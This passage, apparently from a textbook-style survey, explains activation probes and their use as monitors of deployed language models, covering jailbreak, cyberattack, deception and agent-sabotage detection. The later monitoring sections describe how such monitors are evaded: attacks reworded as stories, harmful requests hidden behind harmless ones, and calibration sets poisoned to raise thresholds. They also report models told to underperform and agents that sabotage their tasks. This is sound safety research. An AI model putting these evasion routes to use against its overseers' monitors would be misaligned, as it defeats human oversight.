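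Conditioning can also reveal a dependence. In the product example, the second coordinate alone has no mutual information with the label, but it determines the label once the sign of the first is known.

Choosing Z takes judgement. The text determines the activations, so conditioning on the full text makes the MI zero for every property. Controlling for something that is part of the property, such as the mention of a poison when the property is harmfulness, removes dependence the analyst wants to measure.

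### Matched prompts and simple baselines

The most direct control is to balance the data. Keeping only 100 prompts from each of the first four rows of the table discards 600 prompts but makes length independent of harmfulness, and the activation's accuracy drops to 50%.

Matched pairs control for several features at once. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) uses 16 pairs of prompts to build a probe for whether a model is being tested or used for real. Each pair presents one task in two framings, matched in style, length and topic. Subtracting one prompt's activation vector from the other's largely cancels what the two prompts share. Some of the test framings explicitly mention a benchmark or test, so the probe could still be detecting that wording.

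If matching is impractical, the analyst can compare the probe with classifiers that use only surface features. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues did this for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025). Their difference-of-means probe separated test prompts from real ones with an AUC of 0.816, compared with 0.584 for prompt length, 0.598 for the number of special characters and 0.517 for random directions. They chose the probe's layer on the same dataset, so 0.816 is probably a little high, but the margin over the baselines is too large for layer selection to explain.

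These baselines rule out only the features they contain. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the prompts their probe classified as tests often had more structure or formatting, and that it misclassified real users' maths questions that resembled benchmark items. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, tested whether such a probe responds to format, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. She trained a standard probe to separate benchmark questions from real user requests, with the two sets matched for length. She then had another model rewrite user requests as benchmark-style questions. She trained a second, paired probe on all four kinds of prompt in the table, so that format no longer predicted the label.

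| Prompts | Standard probe: classified as tests | Paired probe: classified as tests |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Opening lines from a dialogue benchmark | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The standard probe had learned the format. Rewriting the requests in a formal tone, without the benchmark layout, did not fool it.

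The paired probe looks much better, but it may have learned to recognise where the prompts came from. All the real requests came from one collection of user conversations, and all the conversational test prompts came from one dialogue benchmark. The probe also classified none of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as tests, which suggests that it had not learned to recognise tests in general.

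A confound distorts the measurement less when the activations also contain the property itself. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known tense, voice, sentiment and subject area, and varied the correlation between two of these concepts in the training data. Their probes' scores stayed steady up to a correlation of 0.5 and worsened above it. The correlation between length and harmfulness in the table of prompts above is higher, at 0.6.

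### Splits grouped by source

Random splits hide confounding by source because every source appears in both the training and the test set. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, for example, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) fine-tuned 20 copies of the language model Qwen3-8B to keep a secret word, with four copies for each of five words. They then used a linear probe to identify the word from a copy's activations, or to recognise the original model. The probe was right more than 98% of the time in every condition, even when the copy was answering unrelated questions such as "What is 15 times 27?"

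Bersia and Gaintseva warn that their cross-validation did not group examples by copy. Each fine-tuned copy may have distinctive activations, and a probe could learn which copies go with which word. The probe would then do just as well if someone assigned the five words to the 20 copies at random.

Holding out whole copies fixes this, for example by training on three copies for each word and testing on the fourth. The permutation test should likewise shuffle labels between whole copies, not single examples. Bersia and Gaintseva also trained probes on copies from one fine-tuning condition and tested them on copies from others, and they report that the probes could still detect the trace of the word. This is better evidence, but copies with the same word also had similar training data, so the probes may have detected something other than the word itself.

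For text, the groups might be datasets, authors, prompt templates or the models that generated the examples. If each class comes from a single source, no split can separate the property from the source, so the analyst needs more data.

### Auditing many concepts at once

Controlling for one variable at a time becomes awkward when dozens of properties are correlated. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, divide a layer's variance among all the labelled concepts and the outcome that the network predicts. The method, ICON, works in two steps:

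1. Find the weighted sum of concepts and the weighted sum of activations with the highest covariance. Remove both from the data and repeat until further pairs add little.
2. Divide the variance that each pair explains among the concepts, starting with the one that has the largest weight. Each later concept gets only what the earlier ones did not explain.

ICON assigns the variance that two correlated concepts share to the stronger concept. This is a convention, because the data do not determine how to divide the shared variance. ICON also reports the proportion of variance that none of the concepts explains.

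In one test, Rane and colleagues audited a skin-cancer classifier for a microscope-lens artefact that had never appeared in its training images. They pasted the artefact into more and more of the melanoma images in the audit data, raising the correlation between artefact and diagnosis from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON always assigned the artefact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers, but a linear probe's score for it rose to as much as 12% of the total.

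In an ordinary audit, the early layers of this classifier encoded the artefact, but the later ones filtered it out. A second classifier, trained on data with the artefact in 40% of melanoma images, kept a large share of the information about the artefact up to the output.

ICON also attributed the last-layer activations of a brain-scan classifier for binge drinking mainly to sex. The classifier's accuracy fell from 60.0% to 53.3% when the team retrained it on a sex-balanced subsample. This drop is consistent with ICON's result, though the smaller training set may explain some of it.

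A concept can explain a small share of the variance and still be important to the network. In the running example, the label explains only 0.1% of the variance of H, but a linear readout predicts it with 97.7% accuracy, and later layers could rely entirely on that readout's direction. ICON assumes linear encoding, so a concept encoded as a product of coordinates would appear in the unexplained share.

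### Decodable but unused

A network with two hidden units can compute the absolute value of a number x as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The units also encode the sign of x, because only the first is active when x is positive and only the second when x is negative. A linear probe on them would read the sign with 100% accuracy. But the network's output is the sum of the two units, which is the same for x and −x, so the network does not use the sign information.

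Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) found the same gap in trained language networks in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. The networks had to decide whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, the main verb of every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Comparison networks trained on the same number of examples with mixed tenses. Probes then predicted tense from the sentence vectors of both kinds of network.

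For a network that averages its vectors over the words, probe accuracy was 82.8% after past-tense training and 82.9% after mixed training. Across 12 such comparisons, covering four architectures and three properties (tense, and whether the subject and the object were singular or plural), accuracy was never more than 2.7 points lower when the training task did not need the property. Memorised words can't explain this, because the probes' training and test sets shared no target words.

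Much of the information came from the networks' initial pretrained word vectors. When the averaging network started with random vectors instead, the accuracy of predicting tense from its activations dropped from 82.5% to 61.4%, where chance is 50%. Ravichander and colleagues changed what the task required, but did not remove any information from the activations that a linear or nonlinear probe could read. Their result shows that a network can encode a property its task does not need, but not whether the network's answers would change with tense if it were given sentences in other tenses.

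### Erasing a property

Researchers can test whether a network uses a property by removing it from the activations and seeing whether the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) applies this test to BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. It erases a property such as part of speech and measures the effect on the model's word predictions. High probe accuracy did not mean that the model relied on the property.

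A common way to erase a property is to train a linear classifier for it, project out the classifier's direction, and repeat until no linear classifier beats chance. This may remove many directions and damage unrelated information, so its effect needs to be compared with the effect of removing the same number of random directions.

Belrose and colleagues (2023) found a formula that removes all linearly readable information in a single step and changes the activations as little as possible. For a binary label, let Δ be the difference between the two class means, μ the overall mean and Σ the covariance matrix of all the activations. Then

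h′ = h − Δ · ( Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) ) / ( Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ Δ )

This moves both class means to μ. Any linear score w·h′ + b then has the same average under both labels. Because the logistic loss is convex, replacing every score with that average cannot increase the expected loss, so no logistic regression can achieve a lower expected loss than one that ignores the activations.

In the absolute-value network, with x distributed symmetrically around zero, the formula sets both hidden units to |x|/2. This removes the sign of x but leaves the output unchanged, which confirms that the network does not use the sign.

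After linear erasure, a nonlinear function of the activations can still recover information that does not show in the class means. In the product example, both class means are zero, so Δ is zero and the formula erases nothing. A probe with one hidden layer would still predict the label perfectly, and the network's next layer could too. Repeated projection can also leave such information in place. If linear erasure has no effect on the output, the network may still be using the property, either by decoding it nonlinearly or by recovering it from other token positions.

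If erasure changes the output, the cause may be a confound. In the table of prompts above, the class means differ only because the activation varies with prompt length, so erasing "harmfulness" would erase some information about length instead. Estimating the means on length-matched prompts avoids this mistake.

### Steering along a probe direction

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the network runs. When Nanda and colleagues used steering to edit the Othello model's board representation, its predicted legal moves changed to match the edited board, which is good evidence that the model uses those directions. Steering along other probe directions has had no such effect.

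In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) studied hallucinations, which are false answers that a model presents as fact. They asked seven language models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, 500 trivia questions and trained linear probes to predict which answers were wrong. The probes' best AUCs ranged from 0.58 to 0.73. They then steered each model along the difference between the class means, at one layer and at the last position before the answer. They tried six settings, up to three standard deviations in either direction. No wrong answer became correct in any of the 42 combinations of model and setting.

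Roy and colleagues offer two explanations. The direction may only be correlated with hallucination, or an intervention at a single layer and position may be too limited to work. Their criterion is also demanding, because steering towards "correct" cannot supply the name of a prize winner that the model never learned. The rate stayed at 0% even when the models sampled their answers at random, although resampling alone would normally turn a few wrong answers into right ones. It would help to know how much, if at all, the steering changed the outputs.

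The probes were also no better at detecting errors than a simple baseline, the average probability that a model gave to its own answer. The baseline had a higher AUC than the probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. According to the results table, the gap was 0.101 for Pythia-6.9B and 0.081 for Qwen2.5-7B (the introduction gives 0.157 and 0.087). The probe's advantage is that it can run before the model starts its answer.

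Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result with their probe for whether a model is being tested. They instructed Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to do badly on questions about hazardous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering along the probe direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. They suggest that the model's underperformance did not rely on its representation of being tested, which is plausible because it had been told to underperform.

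Steering can also succeed for the wrong reason. Nguyen and colleagues steered with features from a sparse autoencoder, and the best one recovered 25% of the lost accuracy. A feature for cute Japanese emoticons, which should have been irrelevant, recovered almost 22%. Mueller and colleagues found that steering with a feature that seemed to represent a single concept often changed several. A change in the output is therefore weak evidence unless unrelated directions of the same size have less effect and other properties do not change.

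### Structure in the data and structure in the network

A broader objection to studying activations in isolation is that they are functions of the input, so they can reflect regularities in the input that the network does not use. For example, a network might estimate house prices from floor area and number of rooms. Because city homes tend to be smaller, a probe on the network's activations could predict whether a house is in a city, perhaps quite accurately. The probe would be relying on the correlation between size and location in the housing data. The network has no input for location, and it may treat a small house in a village exactly like a small flat in a city.

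One reply is to measure how much the network adds by running the same kind of probe on the raw input or on an untrained network. If the probe does as well there, the dependence is little evidence of what the network learned. For text, the embedding layer is a convenient baseline, and Abdelwahab and colleagues' probes could already detect ambition there. The Othello model passes this test easily, since nonlinear probes did far better on the trained network than on a random one. But passing shows only that training made the property easier for a probe to detect. The property could still be a by-product of some other computation, as the sign is in the absolute-value network.

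Another reply is that some applications don't require the network to use the property. A monitor for harmful requests only needs activations that vary reliably with harmfulness. The objection still partly applies, because a correlation that comes from the data can disappear when the inputs change.

A third response is to choose directions using the rest of the network, for example its weights or the gradients of its output. This is easy in the absolute-value network, where the output weights are equal and the difference between the two units therefore cannot affect the result. It is harder in a language model, because many later components use each activation vector, most of them nonlinearly. Researchers usually have to intervene on the activations to find out what affects the output.

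Weights cannot fully replace data, though, because someone who knows every weight of a classifier that separates A from B still needs examples to find out what A and B are.

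## Monitoring deployed models with activation probes

An activation monitor applies a probe to a deployed model's activations and raises an alarm when the probe's score is high. Developers use these monitors mainly to detect misuse, such as requests for help with a cyberattack. The most important measure of a monitor is how many harmful requests it catches at a false-alarm rate the developer can tolerate.

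The main reason to monitor activations is that it costs less than the usual alternative, a second language model that reads every conversation. Kramár and colleagues note that a second model as capable as the first can double the cost of a service. A probe reuses numbers that the first model already computes. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, calculate that a linear probe on 46 layers of width 4,096 needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. Recording the activations adds little delay. When Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, recorded one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model, the slowdown was too small to measure for single requests and 0.067% for batches of eight.

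Probes also take little enough compute that monitoring many properties at once is practical. Abdelwahab and colleagues propose a large collection of small linear probes that each track one concept word by word. Prompting a language model separately for every concept would take far too much compute.

### From a score to an alarm

Most probes can score every token, and the monitor has to combine these scores into one. An average works well if the whole text contributes evidence. The highest score works better if a single passage gives the request away, but then one odd token can set off an alarm. A compromise is to average the scores within a short sliding window and take the highest window average. A monitor that has to act while the model is still writing can keep a running average:

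m_t = α s_t + (1 − α) m_{t−1}

Here s_t is the score at token t, and α determines how quickly older scores fade. The monitor has to store only one number between tokens.

An alarm goes off when the pooled score passes a threshold. Developers usually set the threshold so that only a chosen share of harmless traffic, the false-positive rate, exceeds it. The alarm may block the response or escalate the conversation to a larger, more accurate classifier. Escalating a harmless conversation wastes some computation but does not affect the user, so a monitor that only escalates can have a much lower threshold.

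### What a given dependence is worth

In the running example, the strength of the dependence limits how many harmful inputs the monitor can catch at a given false-positive rate. The best score, u·h, is normally distributed under both labels, with the same variance and with means δ standard deviations apart. A threshold that flags a share f of harmless inputs lies z_f standard deviations above their mean, where Φ(z_f) = 1 − f. The monitor then catches a share Φ(δ − z_f) of the harmful inputs. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, z_f is 3.09.

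| | δ = 2 | δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| MI with a balanced label | 0.34 nats | 0.63 nats |
| AUC | 0.92 | 0.998 |
| Harmful inputs caught at a 5% false-positive rate | 64% | 99% |
| Caught at 1% | 37% | 95% |
| Caught at 0.1% | 14% | 82% |

The monitor has an AUC of 0.92 but misses 86% of harmful inputs at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. AUC averages performance over all possible thresholds, most of which would flag too much harmless traffic to be useful.

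Harmful requests are also rare. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Out of a million requests, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and about 1,000 harmless ones, so only 8% of its alarms are true. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, 99.9% of its alarms would be true. For half of the alarms on real traffic to be true at the same catch rate, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, which requires a δ of about 5.

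A weaker probe can be useful if the requests it flags go to a larger classifier. With δ = 4 and a false-positive rate of 5%, a probe sends the larger classifier 99% of the harmful requests but only about 5% of the total traffic. With δ = 2 and the same false-positive rate, it would miss more than a third of the harmful requests.

### High-stakes conversations

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes to recognise conversations that could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical advice. The probes used activations from one layer of Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-4o wrote the training examples, and the team removed those where particular words revealed the label. They tested the probes on six other datasets, also labelled by GPT-4o, including medical notes and conversations about mental health.

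Probes that pooled information from all tokens did best, and probes on the last token alone did poorly. The average AUC was above 0.91, similar to that of language-model classifiers with 8 to 12 billion parameters, with about a millionth of the compute. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes conversations and the best language-model monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither kind of monitor could work alone where false alarms affect users directly.

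Handwritten prompts revealed some of the probe's shortcuts. It classified a question about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit as high-stakes, but not after the team deleted the word "emergency". The probe could also miss a request about "responsible money laundering". Hiding a harmful request behind a harmless one, such as planning a trip to Barcelona, lowered its score.

The probes were weaker partly because their synthetic training data differed from real conversations. Adding just 32 labelled examples from the target datasets improved them considerably, and with more examples they outperformed the best prompted language model. The team did not fine-tune the competing language models on these examples, so it is unclear which kind of monitor would gain more from them.

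They also combined probes with language models by sending the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median to a language model and averaging the two monitors' scores. With a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter classifier as the language model, escalating 40% of conversations worked as well as running the classifier on all of them. Escalating scores near the median suits test sets in which half the conversations are high-stakes. If harmful requests are rare, the requests near the median are ordinary, and a monitor should escalate those with high scores instead.

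### A two-stage monitor for Claude

Cunningham and colleagues built a system of this kind at Anthropic to stop jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. It covers questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first stage is a linear probe that scores every token while the model generates its response.

The labels used to train such a probe each describe a whole exchange. If a harmful and a harmless exchange share a harmless opening, an ordinary loss would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout that opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's loss in proportion to e^s, where s is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens. A low-scoring opening then adds almost nothing to the loss of a harmful exchange, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight. The averaging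 keeps single tokens from triggering alarms.

The team tested this probe on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information. They set every monitor to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary chats. A probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4 let about 1.4% of attacks succeed, nearly matching a text classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Probes on fewer layers did worse. The all-layer probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

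Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's gave better protection than either alone, and better than combining two text classifiers. The probe and the Haiku classifier ranked attacks less similarly than the two text classifiers did, which suggests that activations contain information that these classifiers miss.

In the final system, a high probe score escalates the exchange to the Haiku classifier, and a weighted average of both scores determines whether the exchange is refused. Cunningham and colleagues ran the system for a month on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic without acting on its decisions. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system needed about an eighth as much computation as an earlier version whose first stage was a small language model, and about a fortieth as much as a single classifier run on every exchange.

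The 0.05% flag rate includes both true and false alarms, and the team does not report how many were true. If 1 exchange in 10,000 were harmful and the system flagged all of the harmful ones, four fifths of its flags would be false alarms.

People paid to break the system made about 198,000 attempts and found one high-risk vulnerability, an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. The earlier version, which had no probe, had five in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, testers would find one or none in 198,000 attempts about 48% of the time, so the comparison does not establish that the new system is harder to break, but it does suggest that the large reduction in computation did not make the system much weaker.

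### Attacks inside long prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts, then hid attacks in prompts padded with entire code repositories. The corresponding harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

Averaging over all tokens dilutes the signal from such an attack almost to nothing. Attention weights help, but they are also diluted in long inputs. The token that got 60% of the weight among 100 tokens in the earlier example would get 0.016% among 900,000.

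Taking the highest score avoids this dilution but gives harmless text more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each of 900,000 positions in a harmless prompt had an independent one-in-a-million chance of triggering a false alarm, 59% of such prompts would trigger at least one. As a compromise, the probe that the team selected for further experiments computes attention-weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and takes the highest average. Their MultiMax probe takes the highest token score for each of several learned scoring directions and adds these scores together.

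| Monitor | Attacks missed in long prompts | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Jailbreaks missed in short prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 3.3% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax probe | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.2% | 5.35% |
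| Highest ten-token window (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.4% | 2.64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.7% | 2.04% |

The weighted error combines results from nine test sets and counts false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as missed attacks. Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times the resources of training on short ones. The windowed probe did nearly as well without those extra resources. Kramár and colleagues chose it partly for its test results, so those results may slightly overstate its performance.

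Reworded attacks remained hard to detect. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote attacks as parts of a story, the selected probe missed 42% of them and the prompted Flash model missed 21%. More generally, a dependence measured on ordinary activations may not persist when there is pressure to hide it.

The team also tested a cascade with two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one and leaves the rest to a language model. With 8% of the prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, though the uncertainty was large. Google drew on these findings for the monitors it has since deployed in Gemini, but the experiments covered only users' prompts, not the model's responses.

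### Probes for deception

Deception is harder to label than a harmful request, because whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model represents as true. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to detect strategic deception. Shire and Kim (2026) note in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that these probes distinguished deceptive responses from control responses with an AUC above 0.998. On one dataset, a threshold that flagged 1% of the controls missed 4% of deceptive responses, about the miss rate expected from the running example at that AUC. The false-positive rate in deployment would depend on how closely ordinary conversations resemble the controls.

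In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) tested deception probes on Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The tests included transfer between domains and eight changes of writing style. The probes' AUCs exceeded 0.96 on clean benchmarks, but the probes were very fragile when the data changed. A high score on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a probe detects a general signal of deception.

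Detecting sabotage by AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, is a more realistic test. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compares probes on several large open models with language models that read each episode as text and rate how suspicious each step they check is, from 0 to 100. It concludes that probes detect sabotage effectively and also catch deception that the agents do not put into words. However, the catch rates at 1% false positives use thresholds set on the same episodes used to measure those rates. They therefore show how well the scores separate episodes with sabotage from those without, and a threshold fixed in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

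### Comparison with text-only monitors

Because the text determines the activations, an ideal text monitor would do at least as well as an activation monitor. Gao points out that real text classifiers have limited data and computing power, so activations can still improve their predictions.

The results so far are mixed. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) tested monitors on harmful and harmless prompts from the same source as the training data, then on reworded versions. On the original prompts, every activation monitor had an AUC of at least 0.998. But a classifier based only on word frequencies scored 0.96 to 0.98, so word frequencies alone were mostly enough to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

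Latent Guard, a published activation monitor, fell to a median AUC of 0.62 on the reworded prompts, compared with 0.75 for the word-frequency classifier. Increasing the training examples per class from 100 to 2,000 raised its AUC only from 0.63 to 0.65. Ordinary linear probes beat the word-frequency classifier by 0.06 on average, but they were no better than text classifiers using sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model produces to summarise each sentence.

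The paper also treats the models' refusals as a monitor that needs no extra computation. The models refused about 4.5% of the harmless reworded prompts and 32% of the harmful ones. At the same false-positive rate, Latent Guard caught only 23% of the harmful prompts. It did worse than refusal in 13 models and better in none.

Gao's results are more favourable to probes. On McKenzie and colleagues' task, with thresholds meant to limit false positives to 5%, a word-based classifier caught 38% of high-stakes inputs, an activation probe caught 50%, and the two combined caught 64%. The actual false-positive rate was 1% or less for all three. With thresholds meant to limit false positives to 10%, the classifier and the probe caught about as many as each other (67% and 65%), and the combination caught 74%. Like the Anthropic results, these figures support using activations alongside text. However,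 the word-based classifier was simple, and a stronger text classifier might have left less for the probe to add.

### Thresholds after a model update

Developers often replace their models, and each new version computes different activations. Shire and Kim trained logistic-regression probes to detect harmful prompts, set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, and then applied the same probes and thresholds to updated models. Across 18 combinations of update and dataset, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten and fell by more than half in one.

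Replacing the base version of Mistral-7B with the version trained to follow instructions caused the largest increase in the false-positive rate, from 1.01% to 15.12%. It also raised the share of harmful prompts caught from 40% to 79%. Updating the instruction-following model from version 0.1 to 0.2 lowered that share from 74% to 37%. AUC barely changed in either case, going from 0.917 to 0.911 in the first and from 0.978 to 0.973 in the second.

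An update that raises every score by the same amount leaves AUC unchanged. But at a fixed threshold, if the scores are normally distributed, a shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the false-positive rate from 1% to 15%. With δ = 2, the same shift raises the catch rate from 37% to 83%, close to what happened with Mistral-7B. Most updates also changed the spread of the scores. Among the layers with a clear change in the first group of updates, the new mean and spread together accounted for the new false-positive rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 86% of cases, compared with 27% for a shift in the mean alone.

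The threshold failed in eight of nine cases in the first group, where most updates replaced a base model with an instruction-following one. It failed in only three of nine in the second group, where nearly all the models already followed instructions. The team also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so the type of update may not fully explain the difference.

Developers can detect and repair most of this damage without new labels if they keep a set of harmless prompts. They run the prompts through the updated model and measure the new mean and spread of the probe's scores. Using these numbers, Shire and Kim identified 92% of the layers where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and cleared 90% of the others. A check based on AUC identified only 2% of the damaged layers.

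Resetting the threshold on the new scores brought the false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target in all nine cases of the first group. It did not always restore the catch rate, which was 35% after the reset for the first Mistral update, compared with 40% originally.

The stored prompts must be harmless. With 1,000 of them and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. If an attacker replaces ten of them with harmful prompts that score very high, the threshold moves above the scores of all the remaining harmless prompts. In the tests, the monitor then caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

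### Alarms in agents

Agents complicate the arithmetic because one task gives a monitor many chances to raise a false alarm. If each step of a harmless task has a probability p of triggering one, and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a probe has a 5% false-positive rate per step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 40% after ten steps and 64% after 20. Steps in real tasks are usually correlated, which changes these figures, but the per-step rate alone still does not determine the per-task rate, so the threshold has to be set on whole tasks.

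Gao used a probe to monitor an agent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an attacker hides instructions in the output of a tool that the agent uses. The probe predicted whether a Qwen2.5-7B agent would carry out the hidden instructions from its activations just after it received this output. Each case consisted of ten attempts at the same task. An alarm on any harmless attempt counted as a false alarm for the whole case, so the thresholds had to be strict.

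A probe on the average activation vector had an AUC of 0.92 across single attempts. But at a threshold designed to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions at least once. Thresholds designed for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates on the test cases of 18.7% for another activation probe and 20.0% for that probe combined with a text classifier. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a rate of 18.7% or more would have occurred only about 0.2% of the time. The experiment was small, with two fewer positive cases than Gao had planned, and using one attempt per task would have made the test less demanding.

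Setting a strict threshold also takes many independent examples. If the analyst sets the threshold at the highest score among 59 harmless tasks, there is less than a 5% chance that more than 5% of new harmless tasks will score above it, because 0.95⁵⁹ is 0.048. Limiting the false-positive rate to 0.1% with the same confidence requires about 3,000 tasks, and repeated runs of one task do not count separately.

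In another of Gao's experiments, on web-browsing agents, the probe had an AUC of 0.87, but there were only 23 independent harmless tasks for calibration. With so few, no finite threshold could meet even a 10% limit on the false alarm rate with 95% confidence, so the monitor never raised an alarm.
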